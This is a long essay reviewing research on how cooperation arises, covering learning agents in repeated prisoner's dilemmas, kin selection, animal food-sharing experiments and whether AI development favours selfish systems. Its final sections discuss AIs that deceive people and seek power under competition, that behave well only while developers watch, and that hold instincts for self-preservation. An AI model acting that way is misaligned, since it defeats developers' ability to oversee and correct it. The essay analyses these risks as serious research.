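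Part of the appeal of symbiogenesis comes from the word "symbiosis", which in everyday use suggests that both partners benefit. The biologist Heinrich Anton de Bary used it in 1879 for any close association between different organisms, including parasitism, and most biologists now follow him. So even if symbiosis is everywhere, it may not always benefit both partners.

A merger can begin without mutual benefit. According to Koonin, the first replicators inside cells were probably parasites, and only some of them later became useful. The retroviruses in the human genome got there by infection. Partners can also benefit each other without merging. In Tierra, forming groups allowed every member to be shorter, but each remained a separate program with its own offspring.

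When parties merge completely, they share the same fate, so selection acts mainly on the whole. The parts can still compete, as when some of a body's cells escape the controls on their growth and cause cancer, but most of the competition is now between wholes. In Koonin's model, the cells with helpful replicators drove the empty cells to extinction. A wolf's cells cooperate extremely well with each other, but the wolf still kills deer. A history of mergers may explain why a complex organism holds together, but it gives no reason to expect that organism to treat outsiders well.

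Concern for others requires an agent that wants another to do well, and none of these programs has anything that could count as wanting. Their cooperation is therefore only behaviour, not a drive or a terminal value. A social program in Tierra passes on its neighbour's jump because its marker happens to be where the neighbour's search ends. It can't treat a partner differently from a cheat, and it keeps no record of what either has done, so it can't return or withhold a favour.

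## Learning agents in the repeated prisoner's dilemma

Unlike the self-replicating programs, agents with memories can decide whether to help others based on how others have treated them. Researchers usually study this with the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. The numbers below are your payoffs.

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
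|---|---|---|
| You cooperate | 3 | 0 |
| You defect | 5 | 1 |

Defecting gives a higher payoff whatever the partner does, so two players who each maximise their own payoff in a single round will both defect. They get 1 each, although they would have got 3 each if both had cooperated.

### When cooperation pays

Repetition changes the calculation. Suppose that after every round there is a probability $w$ of another one, and that your partner cooperates until you defect once and then defects forever. If you always cooperate, you can expect a total of

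$$3+3w+3w^2+\dots=\frac{3}{1-w}$$

If you defect from the start, you get 5 once and 1 in every later round, which comes to

$$5+\frac{w}{1-w}$$

Cooperating does at least as well as defecting when $3 \geq 5(1-w)+w$, or $w \geq 1/2$. At $w=0.9$, cooperation earns 30 and defection 14, but at $w=0.25$, cooperation earns 4 and defection about 5.3.

Steady cooperation requires a larger $w$ when the partner is more forgiving. Tit-for-tat cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move. You could exploit it by alternating between defecting and cooperating, which earns 5, then 0, then 5. Two rounds of alternating are worth 5, compared with $3+3w$ for cooperating, so steady cooperation is the better reply only if $w$ is at least 2/3.

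Mutual defection is also stable, however long the future is. Against a partner who always defects, every round in which you cooperate earns 0 instead of 1. Both outcomes are therefore Nash equilibria, meaning that neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024) point out in *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* that complicated games can have infinitely many such equilibria, some of them very bad for everyone. Two perfect optimisers could settle on either defection or cooperation, and optimisation alone does not determine which.

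### Tournaments, mistakes and extortion

To find good strategies, the political scientist Robert Axelrod invited people to submit programs that would play the repeated game against each other. Tit-for-tat, entered by Anatol Rapoport, won this tournament and a second one, whose entrants knew the results of the first. Tit-for-tat can never outscore its partner in a single match, because it defects only after the partner has. But it had the highest total score because it did well with many different partners.

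That success depended on who entered. In a field of programs that always cooperate, the best entry is one that always defects. It also depended on players carrying out their moves correctly. Suppose two tit-for-tat players are cooperating and one defects by accident. The other retaliates in the next round, just as the first goes back to cooperating, and they then take turns defecting. Each averages 2.5 points a round instead of 3, and a second accident may restore cooperation or leave them both defecting.

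Forgiving some defections solves this problem, but a player who forgives too often can be exploited. In a long game, a player who defects once gains 2 immediately and loses 3 in the next round if the partner retaliates. Defecting therefore increases the player's total payoff on average if the partner forgives more than one defection in three.

In 2012 the physicists William Press and Freeman Dyson found strategies that exploit a partner more subtly. One of them looks only at the previous round. It cooperates with probability 11/13 if both players cooperated, 1/2 if only the partner defected, 7/26 if only it defected itself, and 0 if both defected. Over a long game, this forces the relationship

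$$s_X-1=3\,(s_Y-1)$$

where $s_X$ is the extortioner's average payoff and $s_Y$ the partner's. However the partner plays, the extortioner gains three times as much above the mutual-defection payoff of 1.

| Extortioner's partner | Extortioner's average | Partner's average |
|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | 3.73 | 1.91 |
| Always defects | 1 | 1 |
| Plays tit-for-tat | 1 | 1 |
| Uses the same extortion strategy | 1 | 1 |

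A partner that cares only about its own score should give in, since 1.91 is better than 1. The last row shows why extortion may still fail in an evolving population. As extortioners become common, they meet each other more often and earn 1 each, while cooperators who meet each other earn 3 each. Alexander Stewart and Joshua Plotkin made a similar argument in reply to Press and Dyson, and found that evolution in large populations can lead from extortion to generous strategies, which reward cooperation and forgive some defections.

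### Why independent learners defect

Axelrod's entrants wrote their strategies in advance. A learning agent finds one by adjusting its policy, the rule that gives its probability of cooperating in each situation. In the simplest approach, each agent makes small changes that raise its own expected payoff, treating the other agent's policy as fixed. Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, trained pairs of these naive learners in 50 runs, which generally ended in mutual defection. The agents used exact calculations of how small changes would affect their payoffs, so noisy estimates did not cause the defection.

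You can see why from the start of training. Suppose a partner cooperates with probability $a$ after you cooperate and $b$ after you defect. In a long game, always cooperating earns an average of $3a$ a round and always defecting earns $1+4b$. If the partner starts by choosing at random, $a=b=0.5$, so cooperating earns 1.5 and defecting earns 3. Each agent therefore learns to defect more, which makes cooperation even less rewarding for its partner.

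A partner that already reciprocated strongly would teach a naive learner to cooperate. With $a=0.9$ and $b=0.4$, cooperating earns slightly more than defecting, 2.7 against 2.6. But naive learners have little reason to become reciprocators themselves, because reciprocating benefits them only after the partner has learned to respond, and naive learners do not take the partner's learning into account.

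Outside simple games, an agent may need a long series of moves to cooperate or defect. In *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (2017), Leibo and colleagues analysed how independent learners with neural networks behave in such dilemmas. The threshold calculation suggests one way scarcity could matter there. If food is short and taking a partner's share is worth 9 instead of 5, cooperation with an unforgiving partner holds only when $w$ is at least $(9-3)/(9-1)$, or 0.75. Scarcity that raised the value of keeping a partner, for example because neither could hunt alone, would lower the threshold.

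### Taking the partner's learning into account

Foerster and colleagues' method, LOLA, changes what each agent tries to maximise. Let $\theta^1$ and $\theta^2$ be the numbers that determine the two agents' policies, and $V^1$ and $V^2$ their expected payoffs. A naive learner changes its own numbers in the direction that raises its payoff fastest:

$$\theta^1\leftarrow\theta^1+\delta\,\nabla_{\theta^1}V^1$$

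Here $\delta$ is the size of the step, and $\nabla_{\theta^1}V^1$ says how much agent 1's payoff would change with each of its own numbers. A LOLA agent instead tries to maximise the payoff it would get after its partner had taken one naive learning step of size $\eta$. This adds a second term:

$$\theta^1\leftarrow\theta^1+\delta\,\nabla_{\theta^1}V^1+\delta\eta\,\left(\nabla_{\theta^2}V^1\right)^{\top}\nabla_{\theta^1}\nabla_{\theta^2}V^2$$

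The factor $\nabla_{\theta^2}V^1$ measures how much agent 1 would gain from each possible change in its partner. The last factor gives how a change in agent 1 would alter what the partner learns to do. Their product therefore favours changes in agent 1 that lead the partner to learn behaviour that benefits agent 1.

Suppose, with invented figures, that each agent's policy is a single number. Agent 1's is how reliably it returns cooperation, and agent 2's is how often it cooperates. Each unit of reliability currently lowers agent 1's payoff by 1 point, so a naive learner would become less reliable. But agent 1 would gain 4 points for each unit increase in agent 2's cooperation, and each unit of reliability raises agent 2's incentive to cooperate by 3. If $\eta$ is 0.1, the extra term is $4\times3\times0.1=1.2$, which exceeds the loss of 1, so a LOLA agent becomes more reliable.

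In Foerster and colleagues' experiments, pairs of LOLA agents learned to play something close to tit-for-tat. LOLA's learning rule had no built-in reciprocity, whereas some earlier methods trained a cooperative policy and a defecting one and then switched between them. LOLA agents also earned more than naive learners when they played each other, so each agent had an incentive to switch to LOLA. In a round-robin tournament against other learning methods, LOLA had the highest average payoff in the repeated prisoner's dilemma.

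A LOLA agent assumes that its partner is naive, which is wrong when both use LOLA. *COLA* (2022) calls the resulting behaviour "arrogant", because each agent expects to shape the other without having to adapt in return. LOLA can also push agents away from stable points where learning should settle. *Stable Opponent Shaping in Differentiable Games* (2018) attributes this failure to agents acting on the assumption that the opponent will respond, and makes learning more stable partly by restoring a term that Foerster and colleagues had left out.

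Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues developed a method that doesn't require knowledge of the partner's policy or learning rule. Their agent observes a series of games during which its partner learns, and adjusts its own policy to increase its total payoff over the series. It can therefore discover by trial and error how its behaviour affects what the partner does later.

The method has to allow for the fact that a partner normally learns from many games at once. If it learns from a batch of $B$ parallel games, a move in one of them has only a small effect on what the partner learns, but that effect then carries over into all $B$ games. The learning rule makes an action more likely in proportion to the credit it receives, which is

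$$\frac{1}{B}\left(\text{later payoffs in this game}\right)+\frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B}\left(\text{payoffs in all later games of series } b\right)$$

Defecting might gain an agent 2 points in one of 100 parallel games but teach its partner to cooperate slightly less, so that the agent loses an average of 0.05 points over the later games in each series. The credit for defecting then changes by $2/100-0.05=-0.03$, and the agent learns to defect less. If the credit counted only that one game and the later games in its series, the gain of 2 would outweigh the loss of 0.05 and the agent would learn to defect more. Meulemans and colleagues report that agents trained with their rule learned to cooperate in standard social dilemmas, including one that required coordinated series of actions.

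### Cooperation through mutual extortion

A learning-aware agent's best strategy against a naive learner is extortion, because a learner that follows its own payoff can be led to cooperate on bad terms. But Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues found that when two learning-aware agents try to extort each other, each teaches the other to cooperate more. The two extortioners in the earlier table ended up defecting forever instead, because Press and Dyson's strategies are fixed and neither player changes its strategy in response to the other's pressure.

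Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, asked whether this could happen without special mechanisms for modelling a partner's learning. Agüera y Arcas, whose universalist view of cooperation rests largely on mergers, is a co-author. Their agents were small neural networks with a memory of the current match. Such a network can learn in context, meaning it adapts to earlier moves in a match without changing its weights. Training changes the weights more slowly, over many matches.

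Each match lasted 100 rounds. Mutual cooperation gave each player 1 point and mutual defection gave each 0. If only one player defected, it gained 2 points and the player that cooperated lost 1. An agent played half its matches against another learning agent. In the other half, it played against a fixed program with five randomly chosen probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. The agent was not told which kind of partner it had, so it had to work this out from the partner's moves.

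The researchers tried two training methods, one of which was A2C, a standard form of reinforcement learning. In the other, which they call predictive policy improvement, a network learns to predict a whole match, including the agent's own moves. Before each move, the agent uses the network to simulate the next 15 rounds and becomes more likely to choose the move with the better predicted payoff. The network then trains on the resulting matches, so it gradually learns to predict the improved play.

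| Training conditions | Result with both methods |
|---|---|
| Learning agents and random fixed programs, with no labels | Cooperation between learning agents |
| The same partners, but with information identifying them | Mutual defection |
| Another learning agent only | Mutual defection |

The second row is more surprising. An agent given a fixed program's exact probabilities at the start can choose a good reply without studying its partner's moves, so it doesn't develop a habit of adapting during the match that another learner could exploit. The agent can also tell from the added information when its partner is a learner. With no fixed programs, agents don't need to adapt to different partners either. For the predictive agents, this last test also changed the initial training data from matches between the fixed programs to random moves, so it doesn't separate the effect of varied opponents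 during training from the effect of different initial training.

Weis and colleagues tested the explanation in steps. They first trained an agent only against the random fixed programs, and it learned to identify a partner's strategy and find the best reply within a match. They then froze this agent's weights and trained a new agent against it. The new agent learned to exploit the frozen agent's tendency to adapt, and got it to cooperate on unfair terms. With the predictive method, the exploiter scored about 0.9 a round. With A2C it scored about 1.25, more than the reward for mutual cooperation.

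Finally, they paired two exploiters and let both keep learning. Each pushed the other towards cooperation during a match, and training then strengthened the change. The predictive agents became cooperative. Depending on the random start, some pairs of A2C agents began to cooperate but later returned to defecting. A2C agents cooperated with each other in the full experiment, where they also kept playing against fixed programs.

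These agents learned to cooperate because cooperating earned them more reward, and nothing in the experiments suggests that they valued it for its own sake. Early in training, they tried to extort one another at the beginning of a match, and they mostly defected against fixed programs that didn't respond like tit-for-tat. They could have gained by defecting against a partner that always cooperated.

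The result supports the universalist view in one respect, since agents that pursued only their own payoffs came to cooperate without being told to. But small changes in training removed the cooperation altogether. Weis and colleagues suggest that large language models might cooperate for similar reasons, because they learn in context and train on varied behaviour. This remains a conjecture, since the experiments used much smaller networks and one game with two possible moves. The fixed length of the matches is also a limitation, because a perfect reasoner who knew that round 100 was the last would defect in it, then see no reason to cooperate in round 99, and so on back to the first. Weis and colleagues say their networks were small enough to behave roughly as if the game had no end.

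### Agents that predict themselves

All the cooperation described so far has depended on later rounds. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) argue in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* that sufficiently similar agents could cooperate even in a single round. Their theory inspired the predictive training method.

An agent like AIXI has beliefs about its surroundings and treats its own choices as coming from outside those surroundings. The agents in this theory instead have beliefs about whole universes that include themselves. They learn from what they do as well as from what they see, because an agent's choice can be evidence about what kind of universe it is in, and therefore about how similar agents there will choose.

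The standard illustration is a prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of yourself. In Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues' version, each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0. Causal decision theory evaluates an action only by what it causes, so it favours defecting, because your choice has no effect on the copy's. Evidential decision theory evaluates an action by how good the news would be if you learned that you had chosen it. It favours cooperating, because your choice is evidence that your copy chose the same, which means you get 2 if you cooperate and 1 if you defect.

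An agent usually would not know that its partner was a copy, so Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues consider two identical agents that assign a prior probability $\alpha$ to being copies. Otherwise, the agents assume that their policies were drawn independently from the same range of possibilities. They play repeatedly but care only about the current round, so the threat of retaliation does not affect their choices. With these payoffs, cooperating gains an agent 1 compared with defecting if its partner is a copy, and loses it 1 if the partner is independent. An agent should therefore cooperate once it thinks its partner is more likely than not to be a copy.

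Being identical, they always make the same move as each other, and each match is evidence that they are copies. Let $m_k$ be the prior probability that a policy drawn from the range would defect in each of the first $k$ rounds against a partner that also defected. After $k$ rounds of mutual defection, the probability that the partner is a copy is

$$\frac{\alpha}{\alpha+(1-\alpha)\,m_k}$$

This is above one half when $\alpha>m_k/(1+m_k)$. For example, suppose one policy in ten always defects, and half of the other policies still defecting drop out in each round. Then $m_k$ is 0.55 after one round, 0.325 after two and about 0.21 after three. Agents that start with $\alpha=0.2$ need $m_k$ to be below 0.25, so they defect three times and cooperate from then on. Agents that start with $\alpha=0.05$ would need $m_k$ to be below about 0.053, but it never falls below 0.1, so they defect forever.

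The agents in these two cases are equally rational and play the same game, differing only in their starting beliefs. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues give a reason to expect a large $\alpha$. A universe with two identical agents takes only about half as much information to describe as one with two different agents of similar complexity, so an agent that favours simple explanations should take the possibility of copies seriously. They also point out that agents can be similar for ordinary reasons. Several AI systems may run on the same underlying model, animals may share genes (which can also favour helping relatives through kin selection), and separate agents may find similar solutions to the same problem.

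The argument depends heavily on evidential reasoning. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues say they chose it partly because it opens up new ways to cooperate, and partly because current AI models also predict by conditioning on what has already happened. They defend it by arguing that an agent inside the world cannot treat its choices as interventions from outside. Someone who prefers causal decision theory could accept that and still say defecting is better, whatever the copy does. The mathematics shows what follows from evidential reasoning, but not that optimisation tends to produce agents that reason that way.

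The theory also assumes that an agent's beliefs give some positive probability to the true universe, including the agent's own behaviour in it. This is hard because each agent's behaviour depends on its beliefs about the others, whose behaviour depends on their beliefs about it. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues solve the problem with idealised agents that no computer could run, and that all consult the same oracle, a hypothetical device that answers questions about what programs will do. Because they share the oracle, the agents agree to some extent from the start. Real systems would have to approximate both the agents and the oracle, and nobody yet knows how much they would still cooperate.

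Even the ideal agents can get stuck in their usual behaviour if they would take any departure from it as a sign that they live in a universe with low rewards. The same can happen to an AIXI agent with a prior that punishes exploration.

If the agents see no connection between their own choices and those of others, the theory gives the same results as ordinary game theory. Cooperation then depends on a long enough future and on which equilibrium the agents reach.

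## Kindness in humans and other animals

The agents in the repeated games cooperated because they did better by cooperating. People also help strangers who will never return the favour, and many who help want the stranger to do well. They hold cooperation as a terminal value, which is much harder to explain as a product of optimisation in general.

### Why human kindness might be an accident

In the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*, Yudkowsky and Soares begin with the wince people feel when a rock drops on someone else's toe. They guess that early primates, competing in the politics of their groups, needed to predict who was a friend and who was about to betray them. Brains are hard to predict, but each primate had a brain similar to the others', so it could pretend to have another animal's knowledge and preferences and see what it would then think. On this account, the pretence also affected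 the primate's own feelings, so imagining another's pain hurt a little.

In Yudkowsky and Soares's account, human ancestors needed allies, mates and relatives long before they could reason explicitly about any of them, so evolution gave them rough feelings instead. These feelings spread beyond the cases where they were useful, and friendship, romantic love and family love blurred into general goodwill. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine aliens who became good at mathematics before they formed large groups. Such aliens might have instincts for exact degrees of kinship, and treat someone who shares 50% of their ancestry differently from someone who shares 12.5%. They could form alliances by calculation and never feel warmth towards anyone else. Worker ants are much more closely related to their queen than the members of a human organisation of the same size are to one another, so a species similar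 to ants might work together very well without any general sense of friendship.

Culture later extended kindness to more people. Yudkowsky and Soares think that Christianity, which taught that God made all people and gave them equal standing, played a real part in mostly ending slavery. They would like to believe that humanity would have reached the same view another way, but they doubt it.

They argue that gradient descent has no such shortcut, because an AI does not start with a humanlike brain that it could reuse to model people. It can't learn that someone's stubbed toe hurts by imagining stubbing its own. They would be saddened but not shocked if only 1% of alien species cared about beings unlike themselves, and they think an AI is much less likely than an alien species to develop such concern by itself.

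This history is plausible, but parts of it are speculative. Yudkowsky and Soares call their account of the origin of empathy a guess and say that the real story is probably more complicated. An AI that had to predict a copy of itself could also use the shortcut, but this would not help it feel for people. A language model can learn that toes hurt from the many descriptions of human pain in its training data, but learning this is different from caring about it.

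Matthew Barnett, in an online discussion of whether an AI would need innate kindness, puts more weight on culture and less on ancestry. He argues that in societies with working laws, people rarely gain by hurting others. Most people learn this and come to regard hurting others as wrong, so they don't turn violent as soon as circumstances change. A critic objected that people don't turn most useful habits into morals. Using a bookmark is usually a good idea, for example, but nobody thinks it is immoral to go without one. On this view, humans have an innate drive to follow the norms of people they admire, and culture supplies the norms. Barnett replied that people may moralise the habits that earn trust, since a person who thinks stealing is wrong is a safer partner than one who merely sees no benefit in it. His reply explains why moral feelings would be useful, but a mind might still need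 something like the human drive to acquire them.

### Help between relatives

Natural selection can favour costly help without any general goodwill, provided that the help goes to relatives. The biologist W. D. Hamilton expressed the condition as

$$rb>c$$

Here $c$ is what the helper loses, $b$ is what the recipient gains, both measured in offspring, and $r$ is their genetic relatedness. Suppose an animal gives up one offspring of its own so that a relative can raise three more. For a full sibling, $r$ is 0.5 and $rb$ is 1.5, which is greater than $c$, so selection favours helping. For a first cousin, $r$ is 0.125 and $rb$ is 0.375, so selection would favour helping only if the cousin gained more than eight offspring.

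Hatchwell, Gullett and Adams (2014), in *Helping in cooperatively breeding long-tailed tits*, found that helping to raise others' chicks reduced wild birds' survival. *The inclusive fitness controversy* explains that Hamilton's rule, in its most general form, covers all natural selection, and that $r$ can be positive for reasons other than family ties. Biologists therefore disagree about how much the rule explains by itself.

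Eusocial insects, such as ants and honeybees, show the most extreme helping. Their workers largely or entirely give up breeding to raise their mother's offspring. If the mother mates with only one male, a worker is on average as closely related to her siblings as she would be to her own offspring ($r$ = 0.5), so any small advantage in raising siblings favours helping. If the mother mates equally with two males, average relatedness to siblings falls to 0.375, and a worker has to raise four siblings for every three offspring she gives up. With ten males, she has to raise about 1.8 siblings for each offspring.

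Hughes and colleagues (2008) reconstructed the family tree of ants, bees and wasps and inferred that eusociality evolved eight separate times, always in an ancestor whose females mated once. This suggests that eusociality is a convergent trait that evolves only under single mating, although *The evolution of non-reproductive workers in insect colonies with haplodiploid genetics* objects that most of the ancestral species in this group seem to have mated once anyway. If 90% did, all eight independent origins would fall among them by chance 43% of the time, compared with about once in 256 times if only half did.

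In *Maternal manipulation in the social Hymenoptera*, Boomsma (2025) defends the importance of single mating and criticises models that assume otherwise. He says nobody has found multiple mating to be more than a fringe phenomenon in several relevant groups of bees and wasps. That makes the rival models less realistic, but if multiple mating was also rare in the ancestors, finding single mating in eight out of eight cases is less surprising.

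Other evidence doesn't depend on that count. Davies and Gardner (2018), in *Monogamy promotes altruistic sterility in insect societies*, note that monogamy is associated with altruism towards siblings in birds and mammals as well as insects. But in simulations by Nonacs (2011), in *Monogamy and high relatedness do not preferentially favor the evolution of cooperation*, helping often spread faster under multiple mating, because a more varied brood was more likely to include a helper. *Early-season helping yields increasing returns to scale at the onset of eusociality* presents a model in which eusociality can evolve even when females mate two or three times, if colonies grow fast enough. With the growth rate measured in one species of paper wasp, however, it could begin only under single mating. Monogamy is probably a strong aid to eusociality rather than a strict requirement.

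Waibel, Floreano and Keller (2011), in *A Quantitative Test of Hamilton's Rule for the Evolution of Altruism*, used simulated robots, which let them set relatedness, cost and benefit directly. Groups of eight small robots pushed food items to a white wall. A neural network with 33 connections steered each robot and determined whether it kept the reward for an item or split it equally among the other seven. The network's connections were random at first. Over 500 generations, robots with higher scores passed on more of their genes, which then mixed and mutated.

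The researchers adjusted relatedness by varying how many robots in a group were clones. They tried five levels of relatedness with five ratios of cost to benefit, and evolved 20 populations for each combination. In every case, altruism became common when $r$ exceeded $c/b$ and stayed rare below that. For instance, robots with a relatedness of 0.75 evolved to share an item worth 1 when kept and 4 when shared, while robots with a relatedness of 0.25 evolved to keep an item worth 3 when kept and 4 when shared. Where $r$ equalled $c/b$, selection favoured neither behaviour, and the level of sharing drifted.

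The robot experiments show that altruism needs very little intelligence. The robots couldn't remember past encounters, which ruled out reciprocity, and they had nothing resembling empathy. But the experimenters gave them a way to share, so the results don't show how readily evolution would invent one. *Evolutionary robotics simulations help explain why reciprocity is rare in nature* reports that robots without memory evolved to help partners that were clones, but those with unrelated partners actively avoided helping, so they helped less often than they would have by chance.

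These findings support the contrast that Yudkowsky and Soares draw with insects. Self-sacrificing help evolves repeatedly where relatedness is high enough, but there is no reason to expect the same process to produce kindness towards outsiders.

### Animals that give food away

Most primates live among both relatives and non-relatives, and some give food to others without prompting. Burkart, Allon and colleagues (2014), in *The evolutionary origin of human hyper-cooperation*, compared this behaviour in 24 groups from 15 species, including three groups of kindergarten children in Zurich. They placed food on a board outside the animals' cage. An animal could pull a handle to bring the food within reach of others, but couldn't get it for itself, because the food was too far from the handle and the board slid back as soon as the animal let go.

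Burkart and colleagues also ran sessions without food, in case the animals simply liked pulling. They counted only the last two of five test sessions, by which time the animals had had many chances to learn that they would get nothing. If a group kept giving, the researchers ran a further test with a fine mesh in front of the food. An animal that pulled to feed others should then gradually stop.

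The best predictor of giving was how much care infants received from animals other than their mothers. Marmosets and tamarins, small South American monkeys that raise their young together, gave the most among the non-human species. One group of lion tamarins delivered food in 98.6% of trials in its last regular session. The children closely fitted the pattern for other primates. *The Role of Ontogeny in the Evolution of Human Cooperation* reports that people other than the mother provide about half of human childcare after early infancy, whereas other ape mothers provide almost all of it themselves.

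Burkart and colleagues tested several rival explanations. Neither hunting together nor strong bonds between males predicted giving. Tolerance at feeding sites and bonds between mates predicted it weakly, but these effects disappeared once the analysis included infant care.

This complicates the explanation based on similar brains. Chimpanzees can use their own brains as templates for other chimpanzees, and they have plenty of group politics, so if these were enough for kindness, they should give freely. Burkart and colleagues accept that other great apes may help when they see signs of need, which is where the wince would matter most. They suggest that shared childcare added a separate motive to help unasked. Unrelated animals that join these family groups often help as much as relatives do, so goodwill may have extended beyond kin in more than one lineage, by a route that does not depend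 on being human.

There are good reasons for caution, though. *Data simulations of Burkart et al. 2014_The evolutionary origin of human hyper-cooperation* (2021) points out that 11 of the 15 species were each represented by a single group, and groups of the same species can differ. In *Chimpanzees behave prosocially in a group-specific manner* (2021), van Leeuwen, DeTroy and colleagues found that chimpanzees provided resources to others to their own detriment, and that more tolerant groups provided more. By contrast, in *Adult bonobos show no prosociality* (2022), Verspeek, van Leeuwen and colleagues gave a group of 13 bonobos two tests and found no evidence of such giving among the adults. *Proactive prosociality in a cooperatively breeding corvid, the azure-winged magpie (Cyanopica cyana)* also notes that the non-human cooperative breeders in Burkart and colleagues' sample all belonged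 to one monkey family. The primate evidence for convergence therefore comes from only two lineages, those monkeys and humans.

Birds provide a more independent test. Azure-winged magpies, which also breed cooperatively, give food unprompted. In *Exploring the drivers of inter- and intraspecific differences in prosociality*, Brucks, Dam and colleagues (2025) ran a version of the same experiment on four parrot species. A bird that landed on one perch tipped a seesaw, which rolled food within reach of a second perch. They counted a delivery as unprompted if the second perch was empty when the first bird landed.

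| Species | Helpers at the nest | Trials with food delivered | Same test weeks later | Deliveries that were unprompted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eclectus parrot | Yes | 98% | 100% | 100% |
| Blue-headed macaw | No | 94% | not tested | 9% |
| Galah | No | 78% | 47% | 86% |
| African grey parrot | No | 25% | 83% | 10% |

The eclectus result fits the theory about shared care, but the macaws, which don't have helpers at the nest, delivered almost as much food. The greys' score more than tripled when the researchers repeated the test. In earlier experiments where parrots could pass tokens to a partner, the ranking was reversed, with greys helping and macaws not.

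It is also unclear how many of the birds meant to help. Of the 32 tested, 17 landed on the perch about as often when nobody could get food as when a partner could. Two eclectus parrots and two galahs had learned that stepping on the perch could end a control trial early, which brought their next chance to get food sooner. Excluding these four birds lowers the share of trials in which the eclectus parrots delivered food, over all sessions, from 99% to 49%. Brucks and colleagues say that the overall pattern stays similar, but they tested only one group per species and one species with helpers. The birds also gave more to non-relatives than to relatives, which kin selection would not predict, though they had few partners to choose from in their zoo groups.

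*Sex-specific effects of cooperative breeding and colonial nesting on prosociality in corvids* mentions experiments that found helping in rats, dogs and wolves, and others that found none in meerkats. Even reliable helping is hard to interpret. Some monkeys that seemed generous may only have wanted company, according to *The nature of prosociality in chimpanzees*. The same explanation could apply to a rat that frees a trapped companion. To rule out this explanation, an experimenter would have to give the rat company whether or not it helped, or let it free the other animal into a separate space.

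These experiments make it reasonable to suspect that unprompted giving is a convergent drive among animals that raise their young together. They provide little evidence about concern for strangers of every kind, because nearly all the recipients were familiar members of the helper's own group. The main evidence for that wider concern is still human history, which nobody can repeat as an experiment.

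### Whether AI development resembles selection or breeding

If kindness depends on what selection rewards, the kind of selection that will shape AI matters. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) argues that competition will favour selfish systems. Natural selection requires individuals that vary, pass on their traits and leave different numbers of successors because of those traits. AI systems meet these conditions, since companies build many versions, base new ones on old ones, and copy whatever works.

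Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, imagines one AI agent with the rule "don't break the law" and another with the rule "don't get caught breaking the law". The second can do everything the first can, and can also break the law when it expects to go undetected. It may seldom do so, but this will sometimes get better results, and the company that runs it will gain on its rivals. Hendrycks expects many rounds of such competition to favour agents that deceive people and seek power. A few careful developers could not prevent this, because less careful ones would outcompete them. The change could be fast, since software generations might eventually last minutes.

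*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) uses "selfish" for any trait that expands AIs' influence at people's expense. By this definition, an AI that helped people build smarter but less understandable systems would be selfish, even if it wanted nothing for itself.

In terms of Hamilton's rule, copies of an AI have a relatedness of 1 to each other, while people share none of its code. Unguided selection could therefore produce systems that make large sacrifices for their copies, much as the robots did for their clones, but none for humans. Reciprocity might still protect people, but only while they had something to offer.

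The philosophers Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, accept that AI development meets the minimal conditions for natural selection. They object that dog breeding meets them too, yet most dogs are friendly. Breeders decide which animals reproduce, and a dog that attacks people usually leaves no descendants. Developers similarly choose which systems to build on and release, and have reason to reject deceitful ones. On this view, Hendrycks defines selection broadly enough to include breeding but draws conclusions that hold only for blind selection.

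Boudry and Friederich accept that breeding doesn't guarantee safety. People have bred dogs to fight, and armies could do something similar with AI. They agree with Hendrycks that AIs that copied themselves without supervision and competed for resources could become very dangerous. They compare this to domestic animals going feral. Even then, they think intelligent systems would probably plan their own development instead of leaving it to blind selection.

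It is harder to say whether competition takes the choice away from the breeders. Boudry and Friederich reply that competition made flying safer, because passengers avoid airlines that crash. For example, serious security failures before the 1988 Lockerbie bombing contributed to Pan Am's bankruptcy. The comparison is weakest when the harm falls on someone other than the buyer. Passengers want to land safely, but a company might be content with an agent that breaks the law profitably at somebody else's expense. Breeding would then produce what the company wanted, and the result could be much like the one Hendrycks fears.

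Breeders also have to see what they are selecting. Boudry and Friederich quote Darwin's remark that "Man can act only on external and visible characters", which counts against them here. People can see a dog's temper when it bites, but an AI that understood how developers were choosing might behave well only while they watched. Boudry and Friederich answer that an AI would already need to be selfish to hide its motives, so deception can't explain where selfishness came from. That is a fair reply to an argument about gradual selection, but they leave aside Omohundro and Bostrom's argument that an agent with almost any goal has reason to protect itself.

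Boudry (2025), in *The Selfish Machine*, a shorter essay for general readers, admits that breeding can leave older instincts in place. After thousands of years of domestication, dogs still bite and cattle still struggle at slaughter. He would prefer AIs with no instinct for self-preservation. This may be easier to achieve than it was with dogs, because AIs don't descend from wild animals, but developers would still need a way to check that they had succeeded.

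### Whether wiser minds are kinder

A more hopeful argument is that a sufficiently wise AI might become kinder, as many people do when they learn more and reflect on how they live. The original source of its values would then matter less. In *Humans tend to get kinder as they get smarter or wiser*, another part of the supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares accept that some people become kinder this way but deny that it follows from intelligence. They distinguish what a mind wants from what it wants to want. Someone who is sometimes cruel may wish to be gentler, and reflection helps them change. A mind with different wishes about itself would change in a different direction. For example, one that wanted only titanium cubes would get better at producing them as it grew wiser.

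Their example of leaded petrol shows how learning can improve what people do. Legislators with very different politics agreed to act once it was clear that lead damaged children's brains. The evidence changed their policy because they already disliked harming children. A legislator indifferent to children could have fully understood the evidence and seen no reason to act.

The primate experiments do not support the hopeful view that intelligence by itself brings kindness either. Species with larger brains gave away slightly less food, the opposite of what one would expect if that view were right, and the effect vanished when the analysis took shared infant care into account. This is weak evidence, because brain size is a poor measure of wisdom.

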